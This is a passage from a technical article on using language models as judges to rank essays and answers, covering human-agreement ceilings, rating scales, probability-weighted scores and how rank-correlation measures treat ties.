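| 2 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

Uehara's scoring system, which combines speech-timing measurements with a language model's rating, had a correlation of 0.818 with the 80-rater average on 130 of the speeches. Dividing this by 0.99 gives an estimated correlation of 0.83 with the true scores. We would expect the same system's correlation with a single rater to be only 0.83 × 0.61 = 0.50, so someone with only that rater's scores might conclude that the system was mediocre.

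The last two columns also show why a judge can exceed the agreement between two people. Both people make errors that lower their agreement, whereas a perfect judge would add none. Uto simulated 1,000 essays with true scores from 0 to 10 and rater errors with a standard deviation of 2. He measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more heavily than small ones. Agreement was 0.68 between two simulated raters and 0.89 between the true scores and the raters' average. Real data can show the same pattern. In Licht and colleagues' study, experts' direct ratings of the advertisements correlated at 0.85 with the reference scores, compared with 0.91 for Qwen when given no examples.

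The "single-human ceiling" in Uehara's title is therefore the performance of a typical rater, which a judge can exceed. Its value depends on whether "typical" refers to the mean or the median. The raters' mean correlation with the consensus was 0.62, close to the predicted 0.60, but the median was 0.73. Uehara's system beat both, and agreed with the consensus better than 81% of the raters did.

*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) estimates both kinds of limit, for a typical rater and for the average rating, and warns that a model may exceed either through sampling noise. With one verdict on each of the 15 pairs of the six texts, for example, a perfect judge would match 12.1 verdicts on average, but would match 14 or 15 about 16% of the time. With 1,000 verdicts on these pairs, the standard error of its match rate would be about 1.2 percentage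 points.

An analyst can estimate the reliability of an ordering built from comparisons by splitting the verdicts at random into two halves and fitting scores to each. If the two sets of scores correlate at r, the reliability of the full reference is roughly 2r/(1 + r). A correlation of 0.8 would give a reliability of 0.89 and a ceiling of 0.94. Each half needs enough comparisons to satisfy Ford's condition.

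This correction accounts only for random errors. If most crowdworkers mistake anger for fear, both halves will contain the same mistake, and the calculation will count it as part of the true score.

### Accuracy at different gaps

Grouping pairs by the gap between their scores can show whether a judge fails on pairs that are hard for everyone or on pairs that should be easy, which a single accuracy figure can't show. Wijaya, Lo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scientific Discovery Under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings*, where Claude Opus 5.5 compared pairs of drug molecules on solubility, activity at a dopamine receptor, and inhibition of CYP enzymes, which break down many drugs. They divided the gap between each pair's measured values by the standard deviation of that property.

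Opus 5.5 was close to chance on pairs with similar values. Its accuracy generally rose as the gap between the values widened, but reached only about 65% for the widest gaps.

The test compares the model's answers with a measured property of each molecule, so disagreement between people cannot explain the errors. Measurement error could matter for close pairs but is unlikely to reverse the order of many pairs with the widest gaps, so the low accuracy on those pairs probably reflects what the model could not work out about the molecules. The pairs were also harder than average, because Wijaya and colleagues' method sends the model the comparisons that rankers using less compute leave most uncertain. The test covered one language model and three tasks, so its results are weak evidence of how well a judge would rank essays.

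The method is still useful for human orderings, where the formula for the ceiling gives the accuracy expected of a perfect judge at each gap. Such a judge would match 55% of verdicts at a gap of 0.2 and 95% at a gap of 3. A judge that matches 54% at a gap of 0.2 is therefore doing about as well as possible, but if it matches only 65% at a gap of 3, the shortfall can't be explained by ambiguity.

Errors on close pairs may also do less harm. In simulations, Wijaya and colleagues found the best molecules more efficiently when a ranker's errors were concentrated on close pairs than when they were equally likely on every pair.

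### Whether one scale fits at all

All these ceilings assume that a single score per item explains the verdicts. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven open-weight language models. Each model compared 50 items in each of four tasks: judging which joke was funnier, which city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, and whom a self-driving car should sacrifice.

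Their test uses strong stochastic transitivity. If most verdicts favour i over j, and most favour j over k, this property requires the majority for i over k to be at least as large as the larger of the other two majorities. Every model with one score per item and independent, identically distributed noise has this property. Among the six texts, 73% of verdicts favour A over B and 69% favour B over C, so the property requires at least 73% to favour A over C, and 86% do.

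Chawla and colleagues calculated how far the verdicts fell short of this requirement on average and compared this with the shortfall that chance alone would produce if the verdicts followed a single scale. The models' shortfalls were larger than chance could explain, even when the prompt and the order of the two items stayed the same, so a single scale does not describe these verdicts exactly.

It may still be a good approximation, because with so many comparisons the test can detect even small departures from it. The typical excess shortfall ranged from almost zero to about 9 percentage points, depending on the model and task. For jokes, the task most like ranking essays, it ranged from about 1 to 6 points.

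The researchers then fitted a mixture, in which each verdict comes from one of up to five orderings. The mixture usually predicted verdicts on pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ordering did. Its advantage was largest for half-lives and the self-driving car dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

A model can need several orderings even for half-lives, which are a matter of fact, so needing them doesn't necessarily mean that it has several sets of values. Some models seem to be confused about particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings but 41st in its main one.

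Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to human answers to the car dilemmas, collected in a large online experiment called the Moral Machine. The main ordering accounted for 59% of the comparisons and favored children and pregnant women. Another accounted for 26% and favored doctors, executives and people obeying the law over children and pregnant women. The remaining 15% followed an ordering unrelated to the main one.

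Such a mixture lowers the ceiling. If the two larger groups of verdicts always go opposite ways on a pair and the other 15% split evenly, a judge that follows the main ordering perfectly would match 59% + 7.5% = 66.5% of verdicts.

These percentages are shares of comparisons. The mixture doesn't use information about who gave each answer, so the results can't show whether about a quarter of people hold the second view or many people switch between views. Chawla and colleagues also note that correlated noise could produce similar patterns, and that they have no independent evidence for the orderings. An analyst who suspects lasting disagreement can test for this by recording who gave each verdict and checking whether the same readers keep taking the same side.

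### When new readers side with the model

The reference may also be wrong about pairs that people can agree on. In the re-annotation by Licht and colleagues, the new annotators' majority vote matched Qwen on 41 of the 60 strongly contested pairs of immigration answers and matched the reference on one. The other 18 had no clear winner. A statistical method that gave more weight to reliable annotators produced a similar result.

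The researchers kept the two answers in each pair similar in length, so a preference for longer texts is unlikely to explain this. The annotators agreed modestly with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.413, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

When a capable judge and the reference disagree strongly, the reference may therefore be more likely to be wrong. Qwen's ratings would probably correlate better with a more careful set of human judgments than the 0.87 they reach with this collection's reference scores. The 60 pairs were extreme cases, so they can't show how much better, or whether Qwen would also be right about smaller disagreements, where near ties are more common.

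An analyst could use this approach to improve a reference by collecting new verdicts on the pairs where the reference and the judge disagree most. Rechecking only those pairs would bias the result towards the judge, because any reversal in the reference's order would make it agree with the judge. The analyst should also recheck a random sample of pairs where the two agree, because both may be wrong about some of them. The new readers should not see either ranking.

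## Collecting the ratings: the scale, the prompt and how the score is read off

In the six-text example, most of the judge's shortfall came from giving B the same rating as C, D and E. A different scale or prompt might have separated B from the other three. Reading the same output differently might also have separated them, because a language model computes a probability for every possible score, and most users look only at the most likely one.

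### Counting the levels a judge uses

A 101-point scale separates few items if the judge gives most of them a 75 or an 85. To measure this, let p_k be the share of items with rating k. The chance that two items drawn at random have the same rating is the tie probability,

t = Σ p_k²

and the number of effective levels is 1/t. A judge that uses K points equally often has a tie probability of 1/K and therefore K effective levels. Uneven use lowers the number.

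The six texts have one 5, four 4s and one 1. Their tie probability is (1/6)² + (4/6)² + (1/6)² = 0.5, so the judge's five-point scale had two effective levels, the same as an evenly used yes/no verdict. This calculation allows a text to be paired with itself. Among pairs of different texts, the tie rate is 6/15 = 0.4, but in a large collection the two figures are almost the same. For the teacher's 300 essays, two effective levels would leave 22,350 of the 44,850 pairs tied, four would leave 11,100, and eight would leave 5,475.

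Counting the different ratings a judge gives is a poorer measure than effective levels, because a rating used once counts as much as one used thousands of times, and the count grows as more answers are collected. When Gondara and colleagues kept a random third of their answers, one judge's count fell from 37 to about 28, while its effective levels stayed at 7.0.

### How many points to offer

Their study is the most direct test of how the format affects ties. The three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) rated each answer alone with a yes/no verdict, a 1–5 score and a 0–100 score. They also compared each answer with one fixed answer to the same prompt (the "anchored" format) and compared every pair of answers to a prompt (the "tournament"). The ranges below cover the three judges.

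| Format | Effective levels | Prompts where the top score was tied | Top-scored answer was also GPT-4's top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1–5 rating | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0–100 rating | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |
| Anchored comparison | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% | 40–53% |
| Tournament | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% | 38–54% |

The 0–100 scale has twenty times as many points as the 1–5 scale, but in effect it provided only two to three times as many levels because of heaping, the concentration of ratings on a few numbers. Each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, and 75% to 99.6% of ratings were multiples of five, depending on the judge. Four numbers (85, 75, 45 and 65) made up 70% of DeepSeek's ratings.

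Rating format explained 97% of the variation in tie probability across the 15 combinations of format and judge, and the choice of judge explained 0.4%. Part of the format effect is arithmetic, since yes/no verdicts must tie at least half the time whichever judge gives them. When Gondara and colleagues looked only at ties above that unavoidable minimum, format explained 54% of the variation, and most of the rest depended on the specific pairing of judge and format. An analyst can predict roughly how many ties a format will produce, but not exactly how a new judge will spread its ratings across the scale.

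Fewer ties do not guarantee a better ranking. The tournament had by far the most effective levels but agreed with GPT-4 less often than the 0–100 ratings did, partly because of position bias. Among the separate ratings, finer scales agreed better with GPT-4, although tau-b, a common rank correlation, does not show this improvement.

The study has two limitations. All the judges used greedy decoding, in which the model outputs the most likely token (a word or part of a word) at each step, so the tie results for each format apply only to scores read this way. The last column measures agreement with GPT-4's scores instead of human labels, but this doesn't affect the tie results, which need no labels.

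Evidence with human labels comes from search. Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Likert or Not*, asked four language models to rate how relevant documents were to a query. They compared the resulting order with listwise ranking, in which the model reads several documents at once and returns them in order. Their measure, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and rewards putting relevant documents near the top of the first ten. Averaging GPT-4o's results over ten public datasets gives:

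| Method | Average NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| 2-point rating | 0.527 |
| 3-point rating | 0.558 |
| 5-point rating | 0.568 |
| 7-point rating | 0.574 |
| 11-point rating | 0.571 |
| Listwise ranking | 0.585 |

Going from a two-point scale to a five-point scale closed about 70% of the gap to listwise ranking, and adding more points helped little. With an 11-point scale, listwise ranking was significantly better in only 9 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, all on the same three datasets. Listwise ranking also used about 3.4 times as many tokens.

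The result was less favourable to ratings on new data. Godfrey and colleagues built two datasets from tax and accounting documents, with relevance labels that experts produced after the models' training cutoff. Listwise ranking was significantly better in nearly every test, though only slightly better for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models may have seen the public datasets during training, which could make the two methods look more alike than they are. Comparison may also help more on professional tax questions. Either way, a finer scale narrows the gap to listwise ranking but does not reliably close it.

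In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six language models rated 150 items on each of three scales. Agreement between the average human and average model rating was 0.853 on a 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. This seems to favour a shorter scale, but raters could use fractions, so the 0–5 scale did not limit them to six values. The measure of agreement, an intraclass correlation, also falls when a model is consistently harsher than people, even if both put the items in the same order, so these results matter more to someone who needs the scores themselves than to someone who will sort them. The best scale varied between benchmarks, but with only 25 items from each, some of that variation is probably chance.

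A yes/no verdict is a poor choice for ranking. A scale of 5 to 11 points should capture most of the benefit of finer ratings, and a 0–100 scale will probably break some further ties.

### Favoured numbers and unused parts of the scale

Changing only the endpoints of the scale can change the ratings. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave judges the same answers and criteria with thirteen different ranges, including 0 to 5, 0 to 1,000, -5 to 2 and 0.74 to 1.48, then converted all the ratings to a common 0–100 scale. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, an average of 14% of ratings moved by more than 10 points from their value on the 0–5 scale, and 24% did so with the range from 0.74 to 1.48.

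Some of the largest changes occur because models favour certain numbers. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave 78.9% of answers the maximum rating of 5. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common rating was 7.0, which it gave to 58.5% of answers. Converting both scales to 0–100 turns the 5 into 100 but the 7.0 into 80.

The most common rating covered 78.9% of answers on one scale and 58.5% on the other, so some answers that tied on the first scale no longer tied on the second. The new scale must therefore have done more than turn every 5 into a 7.0, which would have left the ranking the same. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the new distinctions matched differences in quality, so an odd range might reduce ties without improving the ranking.

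Sensitivity differed greatly among the seventeen judges. When the range changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, the share of ratings that moved by more than 10 points was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus and 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Larger and more capable models were generally steadier. The prompt's language also mattered. For English answers to a set of difficult open-ended requests, switching GPT-5-mini's instructions from English to Korean raised the share from 29% to 54%. All items in one ranking should therefore get the same range, wording and prompt language.

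The researchers reduced these shifts by telling the judge to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer. On a set of 500 mathematics problems with the 6.2–7.2 scale, the share of ratings that moved by more than 10 points fell from 65% to 3%. The instruction makes scores easier to compare across scales but can make ranking worse. With it, 95% of these answers got the top score, so at least 91% of pairs were tied. Many of the answers may have been equally correct, in which case the ties were right. For essays, though, it would be better to reserve the maximum for rare cases.

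Model judges can also rarely use part of a scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares human and model ratings of six essay traits. People put 25.4% of their individual ratings at the top two levels, 4 and 5, while none of five judges put more than 9.3% of its ratings for any trait there. People gave level 1 in only 11 of 3,096 ratings, but the judges gave it in 2% to 24% of their cases.

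Other judges are too generous. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (Li, Qin and Liu Sheng, 2025) cites an earlier finding that model scores were about 23% higher than human ones. In its own test, Gemini's grades did little to distinguish 246 journal articles, but these all came from three leading journals, so their quality may not have varied much.

A uniformly harsh or generous judge doesn't change the ranking, but a judge that compresses the scale can, by giving the same score to items that people would separate. If a judge gives a 3 to every essay that people would rate 3, 4 or 5, no later adjustment to the scores can recover the order of those essays.

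### Describing the points

A prompt can give only the two ends of a scale or describe what earns each point. Godfrey and colleagues described their relevance levels and got better results than an earlier study that asked for an unexplained number from 0 to 10. The two studies used different versions of GPT-4, so the descriptions may not explain all of the improvement. The formats in Gondara and colleagues' study also differed in how much of the scale they described. The 1–5 prompt named all five points, while the 0–100 prompt described only 0 ("unusable") and 100 ("flawless").

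Detailed descriptions of the scores do not prevent heaping. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had 26 language models and three trained examiners grade answers to questions in the style of the Thai bar exam. The official rubric has eight tiers, based on whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is, and each tier has its own range of half-point scores between 0 and 10. On the 15 answers that all the examiners marked, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nine scores of 3.5 and six of 7.5. Its tie probability was 0.52, equivalent to 1.9 equally used levels on a scale with 21 possible scores. Its written explanations were coherent legal analyses, so it seems to have lost the distinctions between answers when it turned its analysis into a number.

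The rubric in the same study did not cover a common case, in which an answer reaches the right conclusion without naming the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave three such answers 1 or 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Of the 26 models, 22 scored closer to the generous examiners, and none consistently followed the strict one. If the readers behind a reference ordering had taken the strict view, nearly all of these models would have ranked such answers too high. A sentence in the prompt about missing citations might have prevented this, and an analyst can find such gaps by reading a sample of items before finalizing the wording.

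For ranking, a higher score should also always mean a better item. The Thai rubric breaks this rule because its tiers overlap. A score of 5 can mean either of two levels of reasoning, so two answers that fit different descriptions can tie.

### Examples with ratings

Another way to fix the meaning of a scale is to show the judge a few items that people have already rated. In a test of 44 cases in *Who judges the judges?* (2026), adding five such examples for each criterion raised agreement by 11.8, 8.3 and 5.1 percentage points for three small judges. A fourth judge, Qwen3-1.7B, lost 0.2 points overall, but it gained 43.7 points on one criterion and lost 30 on another. With so few cases, these figures are very uncertain, but such large changes in both directions are a reason to test examples before relying on them.

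Examples may help strong judges less. In Licht and colleagues' study, five examples barely changed the correlation between Qwen's scores and the human scores for campaign advertisements.

An analyst could also use the human-rated items after the model has rated everything, by fitting a straight line that converts the model's scores to the human scale. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares this rescaling with putting examples in the prompt, and finds the rescaling unreliable with fewer than about 40 rated items. Rescaling also leaves all the ties in a ranking in place, whereas examples in the prompt can change the order because they change the ratings themselves.

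The examples should normally be the same for every item. If each of the teacher's essays were rated alongside a different example, an essay might get a lower rating merely because its example was unusually good. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a method that picks a new scored example for each request and shows it with all four candidate answers. This is reasonable for choosing among those four, because they share the example.

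### Reasoning before the score

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether language-model judges rate answers more accurately when they explain their view before giving a number. GPT-4o and three smaller models rated each answer on its own from 1 to 9, with or without a brief explanation first. A judge got a pair right if it gave a higher rating to the answer that people had marked as better, and a tie counted as half right.

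With the usual greedy reading, reasoning made little difference. On RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 such pairs, GPT-4o got 85.1% right with reasoning and 84.0% without. Llama-3.1-8B got 69.6% with reasoning and 72.2% without, and the other two models also did slightly better without it.

The results come from 2024 models, with one prompt for each setting and short explanations, so they leave open whether longer reasoning by a newer model would help. They do show that an explanation is not always worth the extra tokens. Reasoning did more harm when Wang and colleagues used more than just the most likely score.

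### Averaging over the possible scores

Before a model outputs a score, it computes a probability for each possible next token. Greedy reading takes the likeliest score and discards the rest. A probability-weighted rating is the average of all the scale points, with each point weighted by its probability. Suppose a judge rates two new texts, G and H, on the 1–5 scale:

| Text | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Likeliest score | Weighted rating |
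|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 5% | 60% | 35% | 4 | 4.3 |
| H | 25% | 60% | 15% | 4 | 3.9 |

For G, the average is 0.05 × 3 + 0.60 × 4 + 0.35 × 5 = 4.3. For H, it is 0.25 × 3 + 0.60 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.9. Greedy reading gives both texts a 4, but the weighted average ranks G first and needs no extra model calls.

Wang and colleagues found that using the average did better than using the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases, covering both separate ratings and side-by-side judgements. For separate ratings without reasoning, using the average raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

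Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's likeliest scores tied on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the averages picked the better answer 72% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the expected gain from breaking ties is 0.17 × 22 = 3.7 points, close to the 4.0 observed. Llama's likeliest scores tied on 35% of pairs, and the averages were right on 69% of those, so the expected gain is 0.35 × 19 = 6.7 points, compared with 7.1 observed.

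A finer scale was no substitute for averaging. With 99 points instead of 9, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs, while Llama's ties fell from 35% to 24%. With averages, the finer scale lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points and left Llama's unchanged. Rounding the averages to whole numbers on the nine-point scale lost much of the gain from averaging, reducing GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.0% to 85.2%. A short scale is therefore enough if the analyst does not round the averages.

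Removing the reasoning step raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points across the four models when Wang and colleagues used the probability-weighted average as the score, but by only 1.4 points when they used the most likely score. Once a model has written that an essay is "good but uneven", the probabilities tend to concentrate on the one score that fits those words. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores was about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without reasoning and about 0.3 with it.

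*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the argument for averaging by proving that two different sets of probabilities can yield the same discrete score but different averages, as happens with G and H. The theorem shows only that such cases exist. Averages also lose information, since a text certain to get a 4 has the same average as one with equal chances of a 3 and a 5.

TrustJudge measures how often a judge's ratings conflict with its own side-by-side verdicts. With ordinary 1–5 ratings from Llama-3.1-70B, 23.3% of pairs conflicted. The paper's method, which asks for a score out of 100 and averages the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, reduced this to 14.9%. Either change alone reduced it only to 17–18%.

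This improvement is weaker evidence for averaging than it looks. The measure counts a pair as a conflict whenever the ratings tie but the side-by-side verdict picks a winner, so breaking ties at random would remove about half of these conflicts without adding any information. In a separate test against human-checked scores, TrustJudge's rating was the closer one in only 51.8% of cases on the five-point scale and 54.5% on the 100-point scale. The accuracy gains on human-labelled pairs in the Wang, Zhang and Choi study are better evidence for averaging.

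An analyst computing these averages should first divide the probability of each valid score by the sum of those probabilities, because some probability usually goes to tokens that are not scores. The formula printed in *TrustJudge* applies an exponential function to the probabilities before dividing. Taken literally, the formula would give a score with 100% probability a weight of only 40% on a five-point scale and pull ratings towards the middle. The exponential should be applied to logits, the raw numbers from which a model computes its probabilities, and the accompanying text mentions converting to logits first.

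### When the probabilities are missing or too concentrated

Averaging requires access to the token probabilities, which many commercial services provide only in part or not at all. For this reason, Godfrey and colleagues ruled out methods that depend on them. Averaging is also simpler on a single-digit scale, because a model may write a longer number such as 87 as more than one token, and the analyst then has to combine the probabilities from several steps.

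Even when the probabilities are available, nearly all of the probability may fall on one score. If a judge gives 99.9% to a 4 for each of two essays, their averages can differ only slightly, and their order may depend on tiny probabilities that have little to do with quality. Those tiny probabilities can still help. When GPT-4o reasoned before scoring, using its average scores gave 87.4% on RewardBench, compared with 85.1% for its most likely scores, though the gain was smaller than without reasoning.

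Models trained to reason at length may be harder to get consistent ratings from. In the *TrustJudge* experiments, averaging reduced the conflict rate from 58.8% to 49.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and from 29.7% to 23.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary model of the same size. The result comes from a single small reasoning model and may not apply to larger ones.

The alternative is to ask for the rating several times and average the results. This works only if the ratings vary, so the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, must be above zero. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports ten ratings of each answer at a temperature of 0.7. At least one in five ratings differed from the most common rating for that answer. A single sampled rating is therefore noisy, but the variation contains information that greedy decoding discards.

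If each sampled rating of G and H follows the probabilities in the table, one rating of each would put G ahead 45% of the time, tie them 42%, and put H ahead 13%. Averaging ten ratings of each would put G ahead about 91% of the time. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many calls. Rating each of the teacher's 300 essays ten times would take 3,000 calls, whereas reading the probabilities would take 300.

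When the judge reasons before scoring, repeated sampling can capture variation that the token probabilities from a single response miss. Those probabilities depend on the explanation before them, in which the judge may have praised the evidence and overlooked the poor structure. A new sample can produce a different explanation and a different score, even if each explanation leads almost with certainty to one number. Wang, Zhang and Choi did not test averages over many explanations, so their finding that reasoning often hurts may not apply to such averages. In a small test, an analyst can have the judge rate 50 items ten times each to see whether the scores vary. If nearly all the repeated ratings agree, more sampling will not break the ties.

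## Measuring agreement when many items share a score

An analyst can measure how well the ratings match the reference ordering in several ways, and the choice matters a lot when many items share a rating. In the six-text example, the judge ordered nine pairs correctly and none wrongly, and tied the other six. Its agreement score can be anywhere from 0.60 to a perfect 1, depending on the measure.

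### Six measures applied to six texts

Most of these measures start from counts of pairs. P is the number of pairs that the judge and the reference put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. T_J is the number of pairs tied only in the judge's ratings, T_H is the number tied only in the reference, and M is the total number of pairs. For the six texts, P = 9, Q = 0, T_J = 6, T_H = 0 and M = 15.

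- Accuracy ignoring ties is P/(P + Q).
- Kendall's tau-a is (P - Q)/M. Ties add nothing to the numerator but still count in M.
- Kendall's tau-b is (P - Q)/√((P + Q + T_J)(P + Q + T_H)). Its denominator shrinks as ties increase.
- Somers' D is (P - Q)/(P + Q + T_J), which leaves out only the pairs that the reference ties. (A second version leaves out the judge's ties instead.)
- Tie-adjusted accuracy is (P + T_J/2)/(P + Q + T_J), which gives half credit for each pair that only the judge ties. It always equals (1 + Somers' D)/2.

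Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks, where each tied item gets the average of the places the tied items occupy. B, C, D and E tie for places 2 to 5 in the judge's ranking, so each gets a rank of 3.5.

| Measure | Six texts as rated | Average after breaking the ties at random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ignoring ties | 9/9 = 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.85 | 0.71 |
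| Tau-b | 9/√(15 × 9) = 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Tau-a | 9/15 = 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Somers' D | 9/15 = 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Tie-adjusted accuracy | (9 + 3)/15 = 0.80 | 0.80 |

Tau-a, Somers' D and tie-adjusted accuracy have the same value before and after ties are broken at random, so they describe the ranking a user gets that way. The other three measures overstate how well that ranking agrees with human comparisons.

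### Why a coarse scale can raise tau-b

When the reference has no ties, tau-b equals tau-a divided by √(1 - t), where t is the fraction of pairs the judge ties. Tau-b is therefore 1.41 times tau-a if the judge ties half of all pairs, and 1.05 times tau-a if it ties a tenth.

This can make a better ranking look worse. Suppose a judge with a finer scale puts the six texts in the order A, B, D, E, C, F. It correctly places B above C, D and E. Its only mistakes are placing C below D and E, and both of those pairs are near ties. Tie-adjusted accuracy rises from 80% to 87%, and the ranking matches 78.6% of new readers' verdicts, up from 74.7%. But tau-b falls from 0.77 to 0.73, and Spearman's rho from 0.85 to 0.83. Tau-b would rise only if the finer scale ordered more than 72% of the formerly tied pairs correctly, even though anything above 50% is better than chance.

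Tau-b is nevertheless a common choice. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) describes it as better suited than tau-a to data with ties, and computes it with the Python library SciPy, where it is the default. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) also reports tau-b to account for ties.

In the study by Gondara and colleagues, the choice between tau-a and tau-b reversed the order of the rating formats. These are the average values within prompts, measured against GPT-4's scores:

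| Judge | Measure | Yes/no | 1–5 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Tau-b | 0.548 | 0.527 | 0.515 |
| | Tau-a | 0.222 | 0.344 | 0.384 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Tau-b | 0.517 | 0.533 | 0.502 |
| | Tau-a | 0.210 | 0.337 | 0.398 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | Tau-b | 0.462 | 0.357 | 0.401 |
| | Tau-a | 0.156 | 0.224 | 0.297 |

Of the five formats, two of which used comparisons, the yes/no verdict had the highest tau-b for DeepSeek and Nemotron and the second-highest for Qwen. But it had the lowest tau-a for DeepSeek and Qwen. It ranked third on tau-a for Nemotron, whose strong position bias made tau-a even lower for both comparison formats. Somers' D was also higher for the 0–100 scale than for the other two rating scales with all three judges.

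Gondara and colleagues attribute the reversal to tau-b's smaller denominator, but that is probably only part of the cause. With about four answers per prompt, the denominator could make the average tau-b roughly one and a half times the average tau-a, but for DeepSeek's yes/no ratings it is two and a half times as large. The rest of the gap probably comes from prompts where the judge gave every answer the same verdict. For such a prompt, tau-a is zero but tau-b is undefined (zero divided by zero), and software often leaves undefined values out of an average.

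Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) had already shown in *Ties Matter* how much these omissions can affect results. They studied metrics, programs that score machine translations, and averaged each metric's tau-b over source sentences. When they sorted Metric-X's scores into a few wide bins, its average tau-b rose sharply, because sentences whose translations all fell into one bin dropped out of the average. MaTESe, a rival metric that produced many ties, averaged 0.281 against 0.270 for Metric-X, but its average covered only 773 sentences, compared with 1,133 for Metric-X. On those 773 sentences, Metric-X averaged 0.296.

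An analyst who averages over groups should therefore keep every group whose items are not all tied in the reference. If the judge gives every item in such a group the same score, its tie-adjusted accuracy for that group is 50%.

### Ties in the human scores and tie calibration

Sometimes a tie is the right answer. In the English-to-German data that Deutsch and colleagues used, 53% of pairs had equal human scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error. They give an example with six translations whose human scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric reproduces the four-way tie but swaps the last two translations, so it gets 14 of the 15 pairs right. Another gives all six translations different scores. It orders the nine untied pairs correctly but misses the six ties. The two metrics have almost the same tau-b values, 0.78 and 0.77.

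Deutsch and colleagues therefore count a pair as correct if the metric and the human scores put it in the same order or both tie it. This would be unfair to metrics with continuous scores, which almost never produce an exact tie, so they add a procedure called tie calibration:

1. List the differences between the metric's scores for every pair of translations.
2. Take each difference in turn as a threshold, and treat any two translations whose scores differ by less than the threshold as tied.
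3. Calculate the accuracy at each threshold and keep the threshold with the highest accuracy.

With tie calibration, the best metric reached 60.5% on the English-to-German data. But a metric that tied every pair got 53.4%, so the result should be reported with this baseline. For Chinese-to-English, a threshold chosen on one year's data worked poorly on another year's, where the share of human ties had risen from 23% to 41%.

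Latent scores fitted to pairwise comparisons almost never tie exactly, so a judge compared with them on this measure would get no credit for its ties. The six-text judge would score 9/15 = 60%. Half credit for ties is usually a better choice when the reference is a set of latent scores, and tie calibration suits human labels in which equal scores mean equal quality.

### Agreement between groups and within them

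When items come in groups, such as answers to one prompt, a correlation over the whole collection can look reasonably high even if the judge can't rank the items within any group. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) gives an example from machine translation. Two of the 26 metrics tested did not use the translation being scored. One used only the source sentence and the other only a reference translation, so both gave every translation of a sentence the same score.

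Over the whole collection, these two metrics' scores correlated with human scores at 0.26 and 0.25, compared with only 0.15 for BLEU, a long-standing metric that does use the translation. Some sentences are harder to translate than others, and the blind metrics' scores could reflect that difference. Among translations of the same sentence, their average correlation with human scores was zero.

Landesberg measured how this affects a judge that has to pick the best answer. The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena (the earlier name of LMArena), with four answers each. Two came from the same Llama-3.3-70B setup, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama-405B. GPT-5 rated every answer separately from 0 to 100.

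GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all answers, but only 0.27 within prompts. GPT-5 tied two-thirds of the pairs within prompts, while the reference tied only 16%. On pairs that neither tied, they agreed 67.6% of the time. Counting ties as half right lowers the figure to 55.2%, equivalent to a tau-a of about 0.10. The average tau-b for the same ratings was 0.26.

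Landesberg's measure of usefulness, called recovery, is the share of the possible gain from selection that the judge achieves:

recovery = (average quality of the judge's picks - average quality of random picks)/(average quality of the best answers - average quality of random picks)

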